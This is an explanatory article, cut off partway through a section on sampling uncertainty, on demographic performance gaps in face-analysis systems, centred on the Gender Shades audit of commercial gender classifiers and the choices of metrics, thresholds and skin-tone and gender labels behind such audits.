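# Demographic bias in AI systems: gender-classification audits and the evidence of unequal performance

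## What a performance gap is and how it is measured

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial gender classifiers, which are programs that label a face image as female or male. Depending on the company, the classifiers mislabeled 6.3% to 12.1% of all faces, but 20.8% to 34.7% of the faces of darker-skinned women.

A performance gap is a difference in a system's error rate between demographic groups. Researchers have looked for such gaps in face recognition, speech recognition, medicine, hiring and public risk scoring. They usually use an audit, a structured test of a system, often run by outsiders who see only its inputs and outputs. Auditors find gaps by disaggregating the results, which means reporting them separately for each group instead of as one average. The groups may be broad, such as women, or intersectional, which means defined by two or more traits,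 such as darker-skinned women.

### Four tasks that start from a face image

Public debate about "facial recognition" often mixes up several kinds of software. Face detection finds whether an image contains a face and, if so, where. Gender classification assigns a single face to one of two categories. Verification compares two images to determine whether they show the same person, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it. Identification takes one image, the probe, and searches for that person in a stored collection, the gallery, which might hold mugshots, driving-licence photos or pictures of gamblers a casino has banned.

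Only verification and identification count as face recognition. Patrick Grother, who tests such software at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), writes in *Face Recognition* (2026) that recognition concerns who is in an image, while analysis concerns what can be said about it. Developers build a gender classifier around two categories, but recognition software has no categories and no built-in representation of any particular person. A neural network turns each face into a list of numbers, and a second step compares two lists to produce a similarity score.

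In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) objected that people widely cited gender-classification results as evidence that face recognition was biased, although nobody had tested face recognition in those studies. The objection was fair, but when the same NIST researchers measured face recognition directly, they found gaps in the majority of the algorithms they tested.

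Software must detect a face before it can do any of the other tasks, and an audit can leave out failures at this step. If an auditor discards every image in which the software found no usable face, the results will overstate how well the software works for a group whose faces it often misses. Grother and colleagues avoid this in verification by giving any comparison with a failed image a similarity score of zero, so the failure counts as an error for the person in the photo.

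### Two kinds of error, and the threshold that trades them

To turn a similarity score into an answer, somebody has to choose a threshold, the score at or above which the system declares a match. A false positive is a declared match between two different people, and the false positive rate is the share of different-person comparisons that reach the threshold. A false negative is a failure to match two images of the same person, and the false negative rate is the share of same-person comparisons that fall below the threshold.

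In a made-up example, group A has five comparisons of two photos of the same person, which score 95, 90, 80, 70 and 55 out of 100, and five comparisons of different people, which score 75, 60, 40, 30 and 20. In group B, the same-person scores are identical, but every different-person score is 10 points higher, so the software rates strangers in that group as more alike.

| Threshold | False negatives, each group (of 5) | False positives, group A (of 5) | False positives, group B (of 5) |
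|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 65 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 78 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 86 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse. Better software can reduce both kinds of error.

Most operators use a single threshold for everybody, so a test that sets a separate threshold for each group can mislead. In the table, at a threshold of 78, the two groups have the same number of false negatives, and the whole gap is in the false positives. A tester who used 78 for A and 86 for B, so that neither group had any false positives, would report two false negatives for A and three for B, and no gap in false positives. Both results would be wrong for a system that uses 78 for everybody. Grother and colleagues found that most academic studies made a version of this mistake, and they recommend reporting both error rates for every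 group at the same fixed threshold.

An error rate therefore applies to a system at a particular setting, and people can disagree about which setting to test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes one such dispute. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photos of members of Congress through Amazon's Rekognition software, which wrongly matched 28 members, disproportionately people of color, to mugshots of other people. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the default threshold of 80%, whereas its documentation recommended 99% for uses such as law enforcement. The ACLU answered that a product with inaccurate defaults and little guidance was dangerous in itself. Amazon had a point about what the test measured, but customers who don't change the threshold will also be using the default.

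Gender classifiers also have thresholds, though customers may never see them. The program typically calculates a probability that the face is male or female, and a cutoff turns that probability into a label. Buolamwini and Gebru pointed out that the three companies had chosen the cutoffs themselves and gave users no way to change them, so users could not choose their own balance of errors.

Which error does more harm depends on how the system is used. NIST contrasts a false negative on a phone, whose owner can try again, with a search that puts the wrong person on a list of candidates for further scrutiny. A false positive on the phone would let a stranger in. In a search for people applying for visas under false names, a false negative helps the person in the photo, whose fraud goes unnoticed, while a false positive could lead to an innocent applicant's detention or deportation. A higher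 error rate therefore does not always disadvantage the group that has it.

Some identification systems run with no effective threshold. An investigator may ask for the 50 most similar faces and get 50 every time, even when the person they are looking for is not in the gallery. The software's false positive rate for absent people is therefore 100% for every group, and the errors that matter are those of the human who reviews the list.

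### What an average hides

Suppose a system handles 1,000 people, with a 1% error rate for 900 of them and a 20% error rate for the other 100. It makes 9 errors in the large group and 20 in the small one, 29 in all, so its overall accuracy is 97.1%. That figure does not show that one in five people in the smaller group gets a wrong result, or that this group accounts for 69% of the errors despite being a tenth of the people.

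The arithmetic is a weighted average:

overall error rate = (share of group A × error rate of A) + (share of group B × error rate of B)

Each group's weight in the average depends on the makeup of the test set, not on the software. The same system would score 98.8% with 990 people in the large group and 10 in the small one, but 89.5% with 500 in each. A high average may mean only that the test included few people for whom the system works badly.

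Reporting accuracy instead of error makes a performance gap harder to see. The two groups in the example have accuracies of 99% and 80%, a ratio of about 1.24, but their error rates of 1% and 20% differ by a factor of 20. Grother and colleagues prefer error rates partly for this reason. They argue that readers stop noticing differences among numbers in the "high nineties", although a fall in the success rate from 98.5% to 97% doubles the number of failures and their cost.

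### Absolute and relative gaps

The gap between two error rates can be measured as a difference or a ratio. With error rates of 20% and 1%, the absolute gap is 19 percentage points (20% − 1%) and the relative gap is a factor of 20 (20% ÷ 1%).

The absolute and relative gaps can change independently. If a new version of the software halves every error rate, the large group's falls from 1% to 0.5% and the small group's from 20% to 10%. Overall accuracy rises to 98.55% and the absolute gap shrinks to 9.5 points, but the small group's error rate is still 20 times the large group's. If the new version instead lowers the rates to 0.1% and 5%, the absolute gap shrinks to 4.9 points while the relative gap grows to 50 times. In that case, a vendor could truthfully say that the gap had narrowed, citing the absolute gap, and a critic citing the relative gap could truthfully say that it had widened.

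The absolute gap is a better measure of harm to the people a system handles today. If a system makes one error in a billion for one group and two in a billion for another, the relative gap is two, but hardly anyone is affected. The Federation of American Scientists nonetheless warns against dismissing relative gaps when error rates are small. Laboratories measure those rates on good photographs, and a large relative gap there may predict a large absolute gap on poor photographs, where errors are common.

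A search through a large gallery can have a similar effect even with good photographs. If a single comparison yields a false positive 3 times in 100,000 for one group and 30 times in 100,000 for another, the absolute gap in verification is 0.027 percentage points. Now consider a search for a person in a gallery of 10,000 other people from the same group. If the search amounts to 10,000 independent comparisons, each with a false positive rate *f*, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *f*)^10,000, or about 26% for the first group and 95% for the second. The relative gap falls from a factor of 10 to under 4, while the absolute gap grows to 69 percentage points. This formula is only a model. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* cautions that some identification algorithms do not work as a series of separate comparisons, and that testers have to measure those directly.

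No official rule determines whether to report a gap as a difference or a ratio. The international standard for such tests, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2024), allows both and sets no limit on how large a gap may be, leaving that to regulators and buyers. A ratio can't be calculated when the better-served group has no errors. Microsoft's gender classifier made none on lighter-skinned men in the 2018 audit, so its relative gap is undefined, although the absolute gap can still be calculated. Slides that NIST (2022) published on such measures still listed zero error rates as an open question. With more than two groups, a tester must also decide what to compare. NIST's current tables give the best and worst groups' false positive rates and the ratio between them. They also compare the worst rate with an average across all groups, which depends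 less on one unusually good result.

Much public disagreement arises because people don't state these choices. In January 2020 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology-policy think tank, defended face recognition in *The Critics Were Wrong*, arguing that the most accurate algorithms in NIST's tests showed no significant demographic bias. It cited 17 verification algorithms with false negative rates of at most 0.49% for Black women and 0.85% for white men. These absolute rates are low, but they cover only one kind of error. NIST's main result was that false positive rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. The two statements are compatible, but readers need both to understand the tests.

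### Three things that "bias" can mean

So far "bias" has meant unequal error rates. The Federation of American Scientists defines it this way for face recognition, where every question has a correct answer because two photos either show the same person or they do not. A disaggregated audit detects this kind of bias. The auditor runs cases with known answers through the system and counts each kind of error by group. Without known answers, the auditor cannot count errors. The audit also does not determine which error rate ought to be equal. When groups differ in their base rate, the share who truly have the property that the system predicts, some fairness criteria conflict with others, as the dispute over criminal risk scores showed.

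Bias can also mean unequal treatment of people who are otherwise identical. A paired test detects this by submitting two inputs that differ only in a sign of group membership, such as one résumé under two names, and checking whether the output changes. The tester does not need to know the correct answer, because the two applications deserve the same response. A paired test will miss a system that ignores the name but still makes more mistakes about one group for another reason.

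Removing one of these biases can introduce the other. In the toy example, separate thresholds of 78 and 86 would eliminate false positives in both groups, but a pair of photos scoring 80 would then count as a match in group A and not in group B. ISO/IEC uses the separate term "differential treatment" for handling people differently according to their group, and gives the example of a system with one model for male faces and another for female faces. Such a design might well reduce a performance gap, but error rates don't determine whether it is acceptable.

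A system can pass both tests and still put a group at a disadvantage, because its developers chose the wrong thing to predict. For example, a hospital might want to offer extra care to its sickest patients and use software that predicts each patient's medical costs. Two groups are equally ill, but one has poorer access to doctors, so its members' care costs $6,000 a year each, compared with $10,000 in the other group. The software predicts every cost perfectly, and the hospital offers extra care to everyone above $8,000. The error rate is zero in both groups, and patients with the same predicted cost get the same decision, yet only the group with better access to doctors receives the extra care. To detect this, an auditor has to compare the system's scores with a separate measure of what the hospital meant to identify, in this case illness, and check whether patients with the same score are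 equally sick in both groups.

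## The Gender Shades audit of 2018

Joy Buolamwini began the project as a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology after commercial face-analysis programs had trouble with her face. Buolamwini and Gebru recount that some companies' software did not detect it and other programs labeled her male. But one person's experience can't establish an error rate for a group, and the tests available in 2017 covered either a different task or different groups.

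### What earlier tests had found

Researchers had already measured performance gaps in face recognition. In *Face Recognition Performance*, Klare, Burge and colleagues (2012) tested six algorithms, three of them commercial, on mugshots from the sheriff's office of Pinellas County, Florida. They grouped the photos by sex, age, and race or ethnicity, with up to 8,000 people in each group and two photos of each person. All three commercial algorithms did worst on women, Black people and people aged 18 to 30. The most accurate one matched 94.4% of same-person pairs for men and 94.4% for white people, but 89.5% for women and 88.7% for Black people.

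Klare and colleagues compared the groups at the same false positive rate, 0.1%, in effect giving each group its own threshold, so they could not have seen the gaps in false positives that NIST later found. They also divided people by one trait at a time and had no separate result for Black women. Buolamwini and Gebru cited the study, which did not cover gender classifiers, as evidence about the face recognition systems that US police use.

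NIST had tested gender classifiers on a far larger scale. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Performance of Automated Gender Classification Algorithms*, Ngan and Grother (2015) ran nine algorithms on 951,766 visa photos and mugshots. Overall accuracy ranged from 88.1% to 96.5%, and every algorithm was less accurate for women than for men, by 1.8 to 12.5 percentage points. Accuracy for women also depended heavily on age. The best algorithm, from the Japanese company NEC, correctly labeled 97.3% of women aged 21 to 30 but 84.1% of women aged 71 to 80, while its accuracy for men fell only from 98.7% to 97.0%.

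NIST had no record of anyone's ethnicity, so Ngan and Grother used nationality as a stand-in. Their results cover 14 places, none of them in Africa or the Caribbean. In Japan, the usual gap in favor of men reversed: one algorithm from the German company Cognitec correctly labeled 99.2% of women but only 78.8% of men. A gap found in one population may be absent or reversed in another, so these results could not show how gender classifiers would perform on darker-skinned Africans.

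### Benchmarks made mostly of lighter faces

To measure performance by skin type, an auditor needs photos of enough people with each type. Buolamwini and Gebru first checked whether two existing benchmarks (standard sets of test photos) had enough. One of the researchers assigned each person a skin type from a single photo.

The first benchmark, IJB-A, came from the US government in 2015 and contained 500 public figures. Its makers aimed for geographic diversity, but 79.6% of the people in it had lighter skin. Adience, a gender-classification benchmark from 2014, consisted of photos uploaded to Flickr. Of the 2,194 people whose skin type was clear enough to label, 86.2% had lighter skin.

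Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of IJB-A, or 22 people, so a classifier could mislabel all of them and still be 95.6% accurate overall. A separate result for the group would be imprecise, since each error would raise the group's error rate by 4.5 percentage points.

The way researchers collect photos can produce this kind of skew. For many large collections, a program first picks out web images that contain a face, so any face it misses is left out of the benchmark. IJB-A's makers avoided automatic detection, but they used photos of public figures, who are disproportionately men. An older benchmark of celebrity photos, Labeled Faces in the Wild, was an estimated 77.5% male and 83.5% white. The developers of the face recognition system DeepFace had reported 97.35% accuracy on it without breaking the result down by race or gender.

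### Building the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark

Buolamwini and Gebru built a test set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from official portraits of 1,270 members of national parliaments. Parliamentarians are public figures with known identities, and government websites publish their photos under permissive licenses. In her 2017 master's thesis, Buolamwini adds that the celebrities in many face datasets look less like the general population because they are under pressure to meet beauty standards.

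Buolamwini needed countries that would supply both women and a range of skin types, so she used the Inter-Parliamentary Union's ranking of parliaments by their share of women. Rwanda led the world with 61.3%, and Senegal and South Africa were the next African countries on the list. Sweden, Finland and Iceland also ranked high and have mostly lighter-skinned populations. The final set has 661 people from Africa and 609 from Europe, but because the parliaments differ greatly in size, South Africa (437) and Sweden (349) supply 62% of the faces.

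Buolamwini and Gebru recorded skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists developed to classify how skin reacts to sunlight. It runs from type I, the lightest, to type VI, the darkest. They preferred it to race because racial categories differ between countries and change over time, and because people within one category can have very different skin. Three annotators, including Buolamwini and Gebru, labeled the photos for gender and skin type, and a board-certified surgical dermatologist then supplied the definitive skin types. The annotators judged gender from each person's name, title and appearance.

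The main analysis combines the six skin types into two groups, "lighter" for types I to III and "darker" for types IV to VI. An annotator working from a photo can easily be off by one type, but that changes the person's group only at the boundary between III and IV. The choice of countries left few people near that boundary. In the preliminary labels in Buolamwini's thesis, only 54 of the 1,270 parliamentarians had type IV skin and 163 had type III. The two groups are therefore clearly separated, but the benchmark provides little information about people in the middle of the scale.

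A single research assistant had assigned those preliminary labels, so the later relabeling offers a rough check on how much the results depend on the annotator. The number of darker-skinned women fell from 281 to about 271, and all three companies' error rates for this group rose by about one percentage point or less. Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned men changed more, from 1.7% in the thesis to 6.0% in the paper.

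Researchers can no longer get the photos from their original source. The Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, explained in *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* that European data protection law now covers many of the images. It promised to release the companies' original responses instead.

### Querying the three services

In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru ran the portraits through gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese computer vision company. Each company sold its classifier through an API, which let a customer's program send an image and receive a classification of "female" or "male". IBM's service also returned a confidence score. Buolamwini and Gebru kept the default settings and compared every classification with the label in the benchmark.

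The auditors chose Microsoft and IBM for their size and Face++ for its location. Earlier research had found that face recognition systems from Western and Asian developers each tended to work better on their own region's population, and the auditors wanted to see whether gender classifiers did too. The benchmark includes no Asian parliament, so they could test only half of that idea. Google offered no public gender classifier at the time.

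None of the companies documented its training data or reported its product's accuracy on existing gender benchmarks, and Face++ disclaimed any warranty of accuracy in its terms of use. The auditors could therefore measure errors but could not inspect the systems to find the causes.

The published error rates appear to leave out faces that a service failed to detect. The percentages in Buolamwini's thesis imply that Microsoft returned a label for all 674 lighter-skinned faces but for only 572 of the 596 darker-skinned ones. Face++ labeled 672 and 558, respectively. Of the 315 darker-skinned men, it labeled 290 and got 2 wrong, an error rate of 0.7%. If the 25 unlabeled men count as failures, the rate is 8.6%. Most of the unlabeled faces came from Senegal and Rwanda, whose photos varied more in pose and lighting, so skin color was not necessarily the reason. NIST's 2015 test had the same weakness.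 One algorithm gave no answer for about 15% of the photos, and Ngan and Grother did not count these as errors.

### The results for four groups

The table gives the error rates Buolamwini and Gebru published, meaning the share of each group that each service mislabeled. The group sizes can be calculated from their percentages.

| Group | People | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 271 | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
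| Darker-skinned men | 318 | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 296 | 1.7% | 6.0% (probably nearer 10%) | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 385 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 1,270 | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

All three services did worst on darker-skinned women. Face++ and IBM mislabeled more than a third of them, in a task where random guessing would be wrong half the time. The largest gap between two groups was in IBM's results, where the error rate was 34.4 percentage points higher for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men.

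The 6.0% error rate listed for Face++ on lighter-skinned women is probably a misprint. Face++ had an error rate of 4.7% on the 681 lighter-skinned faces, or about 32 errors, and about 3 of those were on men. The remaining 29 or so must have been on women, which puts their error rate at nearly 10%, in line with the 9.86% in Buolamwini's thesis.

Results by gender alone or skin type alone would not have shown much of this. Face++ mislabeled 16.5% of darker-skinned people, but almost all of those errors were on women, and its lowest published error rate was for darker-skinned men. All three companies' systems performed worst on darker-skinned women, but the order of the other groups differed. IBM and Microsoft had higher error rates for darker-skinned men than for lighter-skinned women, while Face++ had the reverse.

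Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the benchmark but 61.0% to 72.4% of the errors, depending on the company. Microsoft's classifier, for example, misclassified 20.8% of the 271 darker-skinned women. That is about 56 errors, or 70% of its total of about 80. Lighter-skinned men made up 30.3% of the benchmark and at most 2.4% of the errors. These shares, like overall error rates, depend partly on the makeup of the test set.

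The errors were also mostly in one direction. Face++ labeled about 93 darker-skinned women male and only about 2 darker-skinned men female. A cutoff that favors "male" would produce this kind of imbalance. If the cutoff was the same for everyone, it can't fully explain the errors, because Face++ mislabeled darker-skinned women more than three times as often as lighter-skinned women.

IBM's confidence scores followed a similar pattern. They were close to the maximum of 1 for lighter-skinned women and men but ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women. A customer could have sent low-scoring cases to a person for review. Microsoft and Face++ returned only the label, so their customers did not have this option.

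### Two metric names that appear to be swapped

Buolamwini and Gebru published several other measures for each group, but they appear to have swapped the names of two of them, precision and the true positive rate. Precision, which they call positive predictive value, is the share of a classifier's "female" labels that are correct. The true positive rate is the share of women whom the classifier labels female. Of the two, only precision depends on how many men the classifier labels female.

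Microsoft's results for darker-skinned people show the problem. It correctly labeled 79.2% of about 271 women, which gives 215 correct "female" labels. It mislabeled 6.0% of about 318 men, which adds 19 incorrect ones. The precision is therefore

215 ÷ (215 + 19) ≈ 92%

and the true positive rate is 79.2%. The published table has these the other way round, with 92.1% as the true positive rate and 79.2% as the positive predictive value. The same calculation gives a precision of 98.8% for Face++ and 82.3% for IBM, and both figures appear in the table as true positive rates. In their discussion, too, the authors interpret a high "true positive rate" to mean that a "female" label is likely to be correct, which is what precision measures.

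The row for false positive rates has a related problem. It lists 16.3% for Microsoft on darker-skinned women, but if "female" is the positive result, the rate should be the share of darker-skinned men whom Microsoft labeled female, which was 6.0%. The 16.3% is close to the share of Microsoft's "male" labels on darker faces that were wrong.

None of this affects the headline error rates. Gender Shades calculated them by subtracting figures such as 79.2% from 100%, so 20.8% is the share of darker-skinned women whom Microsoft mislabeled, whatever the metric is called. Ngan and Grother, whose method the paper followed, also define accuracy for women as correctly labeled women divided by all women. The other rows need to be recalculated before they are reused.

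### South Africa as a check on image quality

Skin type is closely correlated with continent in the benchmark. About 86% of the African parliamentarians had darker skin, compared with 3% of the Europeans. The European portraits also tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose. The classifiers might therefore have done worse on darker-skinned people because the African parliaments published lower-quality photos.

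To test this, Buolamwini and Gebru analyzed the South African portraits alone. These had about the same resolution as the European portraits and the most consistent pose and lighting of any country's, and they showed both darker-skinned and lighter-skinned members of parliament.

| South African group | People | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 154 | 23.8% | 36.0% | 33.1% |
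| Darker-skinned men | 192 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 5.7% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 27 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 64 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% |

The error rates for darker-skinned women in this subset are close to those in the full benchmark, and all of Microsoft's errors were on photos of these women. This is good evidence that poor photos from some parliaments did not produce the whole gap. "Gender Shades" similarly concluded only that differences between countries' photos do "not fully account for" the results.

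The comparison among women is less certain than the zero error rates make it appear, because it includes only 27 lighter-skinned women. A classifier with a true error rate of 10% would have about a 6% chance of making no errors on 27 people.

The check also cannot rule out a problem with the photography. Manufacturers often calibrate cameras to expose lighter skin well, so two people photographed with the same camera and lighting may not get equally clear portraits. Microsoft's perfect score on 192 darker-skinned men does not exclude this explanation, because if loss of detail makes a classifier more likely to answer "male", it will lower accuracy for women but not for men.

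Buolamwini's thesis counts 15 darker-skinned women in European parliaments. Microsoft and Face++ mislabeled none of them, but mislabeled 21% and 36% of the darker-skinned women in African parliaments. This could mean that something other than the broad category of darker skin contributed to the errors in the African group. However, the final labels leave only about eight darker-skinned women in the European group, and Buolamwini warns against drawing conclusions from numbers this small.

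### What the audit left open

Buolamwini and Gebru did not claim that skin color caused the errors. They cautioned that darker skin "may be highly correlated with facial geometries or gender display norms" that were uncommon in the companies' training photos. Gender display norms are a culture's customs about how women and men present themselves. In her thesis, Buolamwini gives the example of a classifier that has learned to associate short hair with men and is then used on a population in which women customarily wear short hair.

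The audit could not separate these possibilities because it compared people only by gender and skin type. Any other trait that differed between the groups could have contributed to the gap. Age may have been one, since errors rose steeply for older women in NIST's 2015 test and the audit did not compare women of the same age. Later researchers had to investigate why the services mislabeled some groups more often than others.

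The official portraits were also an easy test because the parliamentarians had cooperated with the photographer, mostly facing the camera with neutral or smiling expressions. "Gender Shades" predicted higher error rates on everyday photos but did not test any. All the subjects were adults, and none came from a parliament in Asia or the Americas. The benchmark had only one photo of each person, so it could not test face recognition, which the paper left to future work.

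Gender Shades had to use the companies' two gender categories. The companies' documentation did not specify whether the labels referred to biological sex or gender identity. The annotators recorded how they perceived each parliamentarian's gender, so the error rates measure disagreement with that perception. The audit has no results for transgender people, or for people who are neither women nor men.

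## How audits assign people to groups and how certain their numbers are

Gender Shades relied on two labels for every face, a skin type and a gender. If a label is wrong, the audit counts that person in the wrong group. Random mistakes mix the groups, which usually makes a real gap look smaller. Other mistakes can exaggerate a gap. For example, an underexposed photo may lead an annotator to rate someone's skin as darker and also cause the software to fail.

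### Rating skin from photographs

The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick introduced his scale in 1975 to help set doses of ultraviolet light for white patients with skin disorders. It had four types, and he added types V and VI for darker skin in 1988. Doctors assign a type by asking how easily a person burns and tans. Howard, Sirotin and colleagues argue in *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (2021) that rating photos, as was done for Gender Shades, almost certainly does not measure Fitzpatrick type.

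Howard and colleagues also tested the Fitzpatrick scale as doctors use it. They measured the faces of 181 Black and 164 white people with a colormeter, a handheld device that lights a small patch of skin and records its color, and asked each person the burning-and-tanning question. Self-reported race explained 72% of the variation in skin lightness, while self-reported Fitzpatrick type explained 48%. The sample favored race as a predictor, because it contained two racial groups whose colormeter readings barely overlapped. Even so, Fitzpatrick type was only weakly related to lightness within each group.

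People who rate the same photo often choose different skin types. In *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications* (Krishnapriya, King and Bowyer, 2021), three raters labeled two sets of nearly 1,000 mugshots of African-American men. All three chose the same type for 36% of the photos in one set and 31% in the other. Showing the raters an example face for each type did not make them more consistent, and correcting the photos' color helped only a little. After the correction, any two raters were within one type of each other on at least 89% of the photos. This supports the decision in Gender Shades to merge the six types into two groups, though merging would work less well in a country where many people have type III or IV skin.

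The sociologist Ellis Monk designed a ten-step scale of perceived skin color that covers a wider range of tones than Fitzpatrick's. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (Schumann, Olanubi, Monk and colleagues, 2023) tested it on 1,515 photos of 19 people. Each photo received 25 ratings, five each from annotators in Brazil, Ghana, Hungary, India and the Philippines. The median rating was within one step of Monk's own label for 18 of the 19 people. But ratings differed systematically between countries, so the groups in an audit can depend on where its annotators live. The paper recommends ten ratings instead of the usual three for difficult photos, with two from each of five regions.

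A single rating on the Monk scale is much less reliable than the median of 25 ratings. In *Skin Tone in the Wild* (Matias, Lobo and colleagues, 2026), extra annotators checked the labels of 1,000 people and agreed exactly in 38.8% of cases and to within one step in 88%. These figures are close to those for the Fitzpatrick scale, although Monk's ten steps leave more room for disagreement than Fitzpatrick's six.

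Annotators also need to see enough of the person. *Skin Deep* (2023) found more agreement on photos of faces than on photos of skin alone, which is a problem for medical datasets made of close-ups. Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of 16,577 dermatology images, has inconsistent skin labels, according to an independent audit that *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) cites. The collection includes labels from two companies, so the 2026 study could check its results against the second set. Other auditors could do the same, because a performance gap that disappears with a different set of labels is weak evidence about the software.

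### Measuring color from pixels

Software can calculate skin color directly from a photo, which eliminates disagreement between raters. A common measure is the individual typology angle:

angle = arctan((L* − 50) ÷ b*) × 180 ÷ π

Here L* is the lightness of the skin pixels, from 0 to 100, and b* is their position between blue and yellow. A higher angle means lighter skin. With L* at 70 and b* at 20, the angle is 45°. If dimmer light lowers L* to 60, the angle drops to about 27°, although the person's skin has not changed. Matias and colleagues point out that the formula also ignores how red the skin is.

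Measured skin lightness can vary more between photos of one person than between groups of people. Howard and colleagues compared photos of each participant taken in the same room, but with different cameras and on different days. The lightness of one person's face varied by 38 or 39 points on average, three times the 13-point difference between the Black and white averages. The correlation between these measurements and the colormeter readings was only 0.45, but it rose to 0.92 when the researchers used a single camera and corrected each photo against a gray background. Pixel color can therefore be used to measure skin lightness in a controlled studio, but not in photos collected from the web.

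A poor measure of skin lightness can also lead an auditor to attribute differences in performance to the wrong trait. Howard and colleagues simulated face recognition scores that depended on skin lightness, age and gender, but not on race. They repeatedly fitted statistical models to these scores, using a standard procedure to choose which traits to include. With colormeter readings, 16.5% of the models wrongly included race. With lightness taken from the loosely controlled photos, 99.6% included race and only 29.2% included lightness. Race often replaced the badly measured lightness because it was closely related to true skin lightness.

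### Race and country of birth

Self-reported race records the social category a person identifies with. Annotators don't have to guess it, but people with similar faces may choose different categories. The Federation of American Scientists notes that studies count many people of mixed race as Black or white, and that Black Americans may differ in appearance from Black people in East Africa. Black and white people can differ in facial structure as well as skin tone, so a performance gap between racial groups does not show which trait caused it. Race is still the more relevant label when an auditor suspects discrimination against a social group. Buolamwini and Gebru, for example, considered it suitable for auditing criminal risk scores.

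Country of birth comes from a passport or visa record, so annotators have little to disagree about, and it is practical for tests with millions of photos. Using it as a substitute for ethnicity or skin type introduces error because it puts everyone born in a country into the same group. In the South African part of Gender Shades, IBM's classifier mislabeled 33.1% of the 154 darker-skinned women and none of the 27 lighter-skinned women. Grouping these 181 women by country would have produced a single error rate of 28.2% and hidden that difference.

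### The objection to labeling gender

Buolamwini and Gebru themselves described the view of gender behind the classifiers' two labels as "reductionist". Os Keyes reviewed 58 papers from three decades of facial recognition research, and Vice reported that more than 90% of them treated gender as binary and more than 70% treated it as unchangeable.

In *How Computers See Gender* (2019), Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker examined ten commercial image-analysis services. Eight offered a gender classifier, all with exactly two categories. These classifiers returned one of the two labels even when both were almost equally probable. Clarifai, for example, labeled one young woman's photo female with a probability of 0.500002.

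To measure errors, the researchers collected 2,450 public Instagram photos that users had tagged with their own gender, 350 for each of seven hashtags. They kept only clear photos of a single face and ran them through four services. The table shows the share of photos each service mislabeled.

| Hashtag | Amazon | Clarifai | IBM | Microsoft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #woman | 0.6% | 4.9% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 1.7% |
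| #man | 4.6% | 1.7% | 2.6% | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| #transwoman | 9.4% | 22.6% | 5.7% | 12.9% | 12.7% |
| #transman | 38.3% | 24.0% | 28.6% | 27.1% | 29.5% |

The other three hashtags were #nonbinary, #genderqueer and #agender. Scheuerman and colleagues set the error rate for these 1,050 photos at 100% without counting, because neither available label could be correct. One genderqueer user's caption asked people not to use "girl" or "she", and every service labeled the photo female.

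People who tag a photo #transman may look different from trans men who don't, and some of the people who used #man may have been trans. Neither problem is likely to explain why the average error rate was 12 times as high for #transman photos as for #man photos.

More recent models still rely on stereotypes about appearance. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on photos of people who had reported their own pronouns. CLIP often misgendered people whose hairstyles did not fit gender stereotypes, such as people with long hair who used "he". BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images, made errors five times as often for people who used "she" as for people who used "he".

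Some researchers conclude that developers should make gender classifiers equally accurate for everyone. Buolamwini and Gebru called on companies to close the error gaps. *Gender Classification and Bias Mitigation in Facial Images* (2020) argues that benchmarks with too few LGBTQ people give a false impression of progress, and *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) proposes letting users correct the label. The main reason is that companies already use these classifiers, so more accurate ones would mislabel fewer people. Scheuerman and colleagues add that a correct label might be affirming for some trans women and men.

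Others conclude that companies should not sell gender classifiers at all. According to SciTechDaily, Scheuerman and colleagues would prefer companies to label visible features, such as "long hair" or "make-up". Their main reason is that gender identity is not visible in a photo, so no amount of training data can make the software reliable. They also cite interviews in which trans people feared that automatic gender labels would threaten their safety, liberty and emotional well-being. Even trying to improve accuracy has a drawback, because developers would have to collect more photos of people who may have good reason to avoid attention.

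The two sides partly disagree about what the label should record. If it records how strangers perceive someone's gender, software can do well. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024) found that every model it studied matched human annotators' judgments of binary gender more than 94% of the time. If the label should record identity, even a model that always agreed with annotators would mislabel some people. Adding a third category does not solve this. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025), a model that could answer "nonbinary" did so for only 332 of 5,675,715 people in AI-generated images. Generated people have no gender identity, so these answers can't be checked against one, but the result suggests that a model may hardly ever use the extra label. Equal accuracy is therefore a realistic goal only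 when the label records perceived gender.

### How far chance can move an error rate

Even with perfect labels, an audit tests only a sample of people, and a different sample would give a somewhat different error rate. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error. For an error rate *p* measured on *n* people, it is approximately

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

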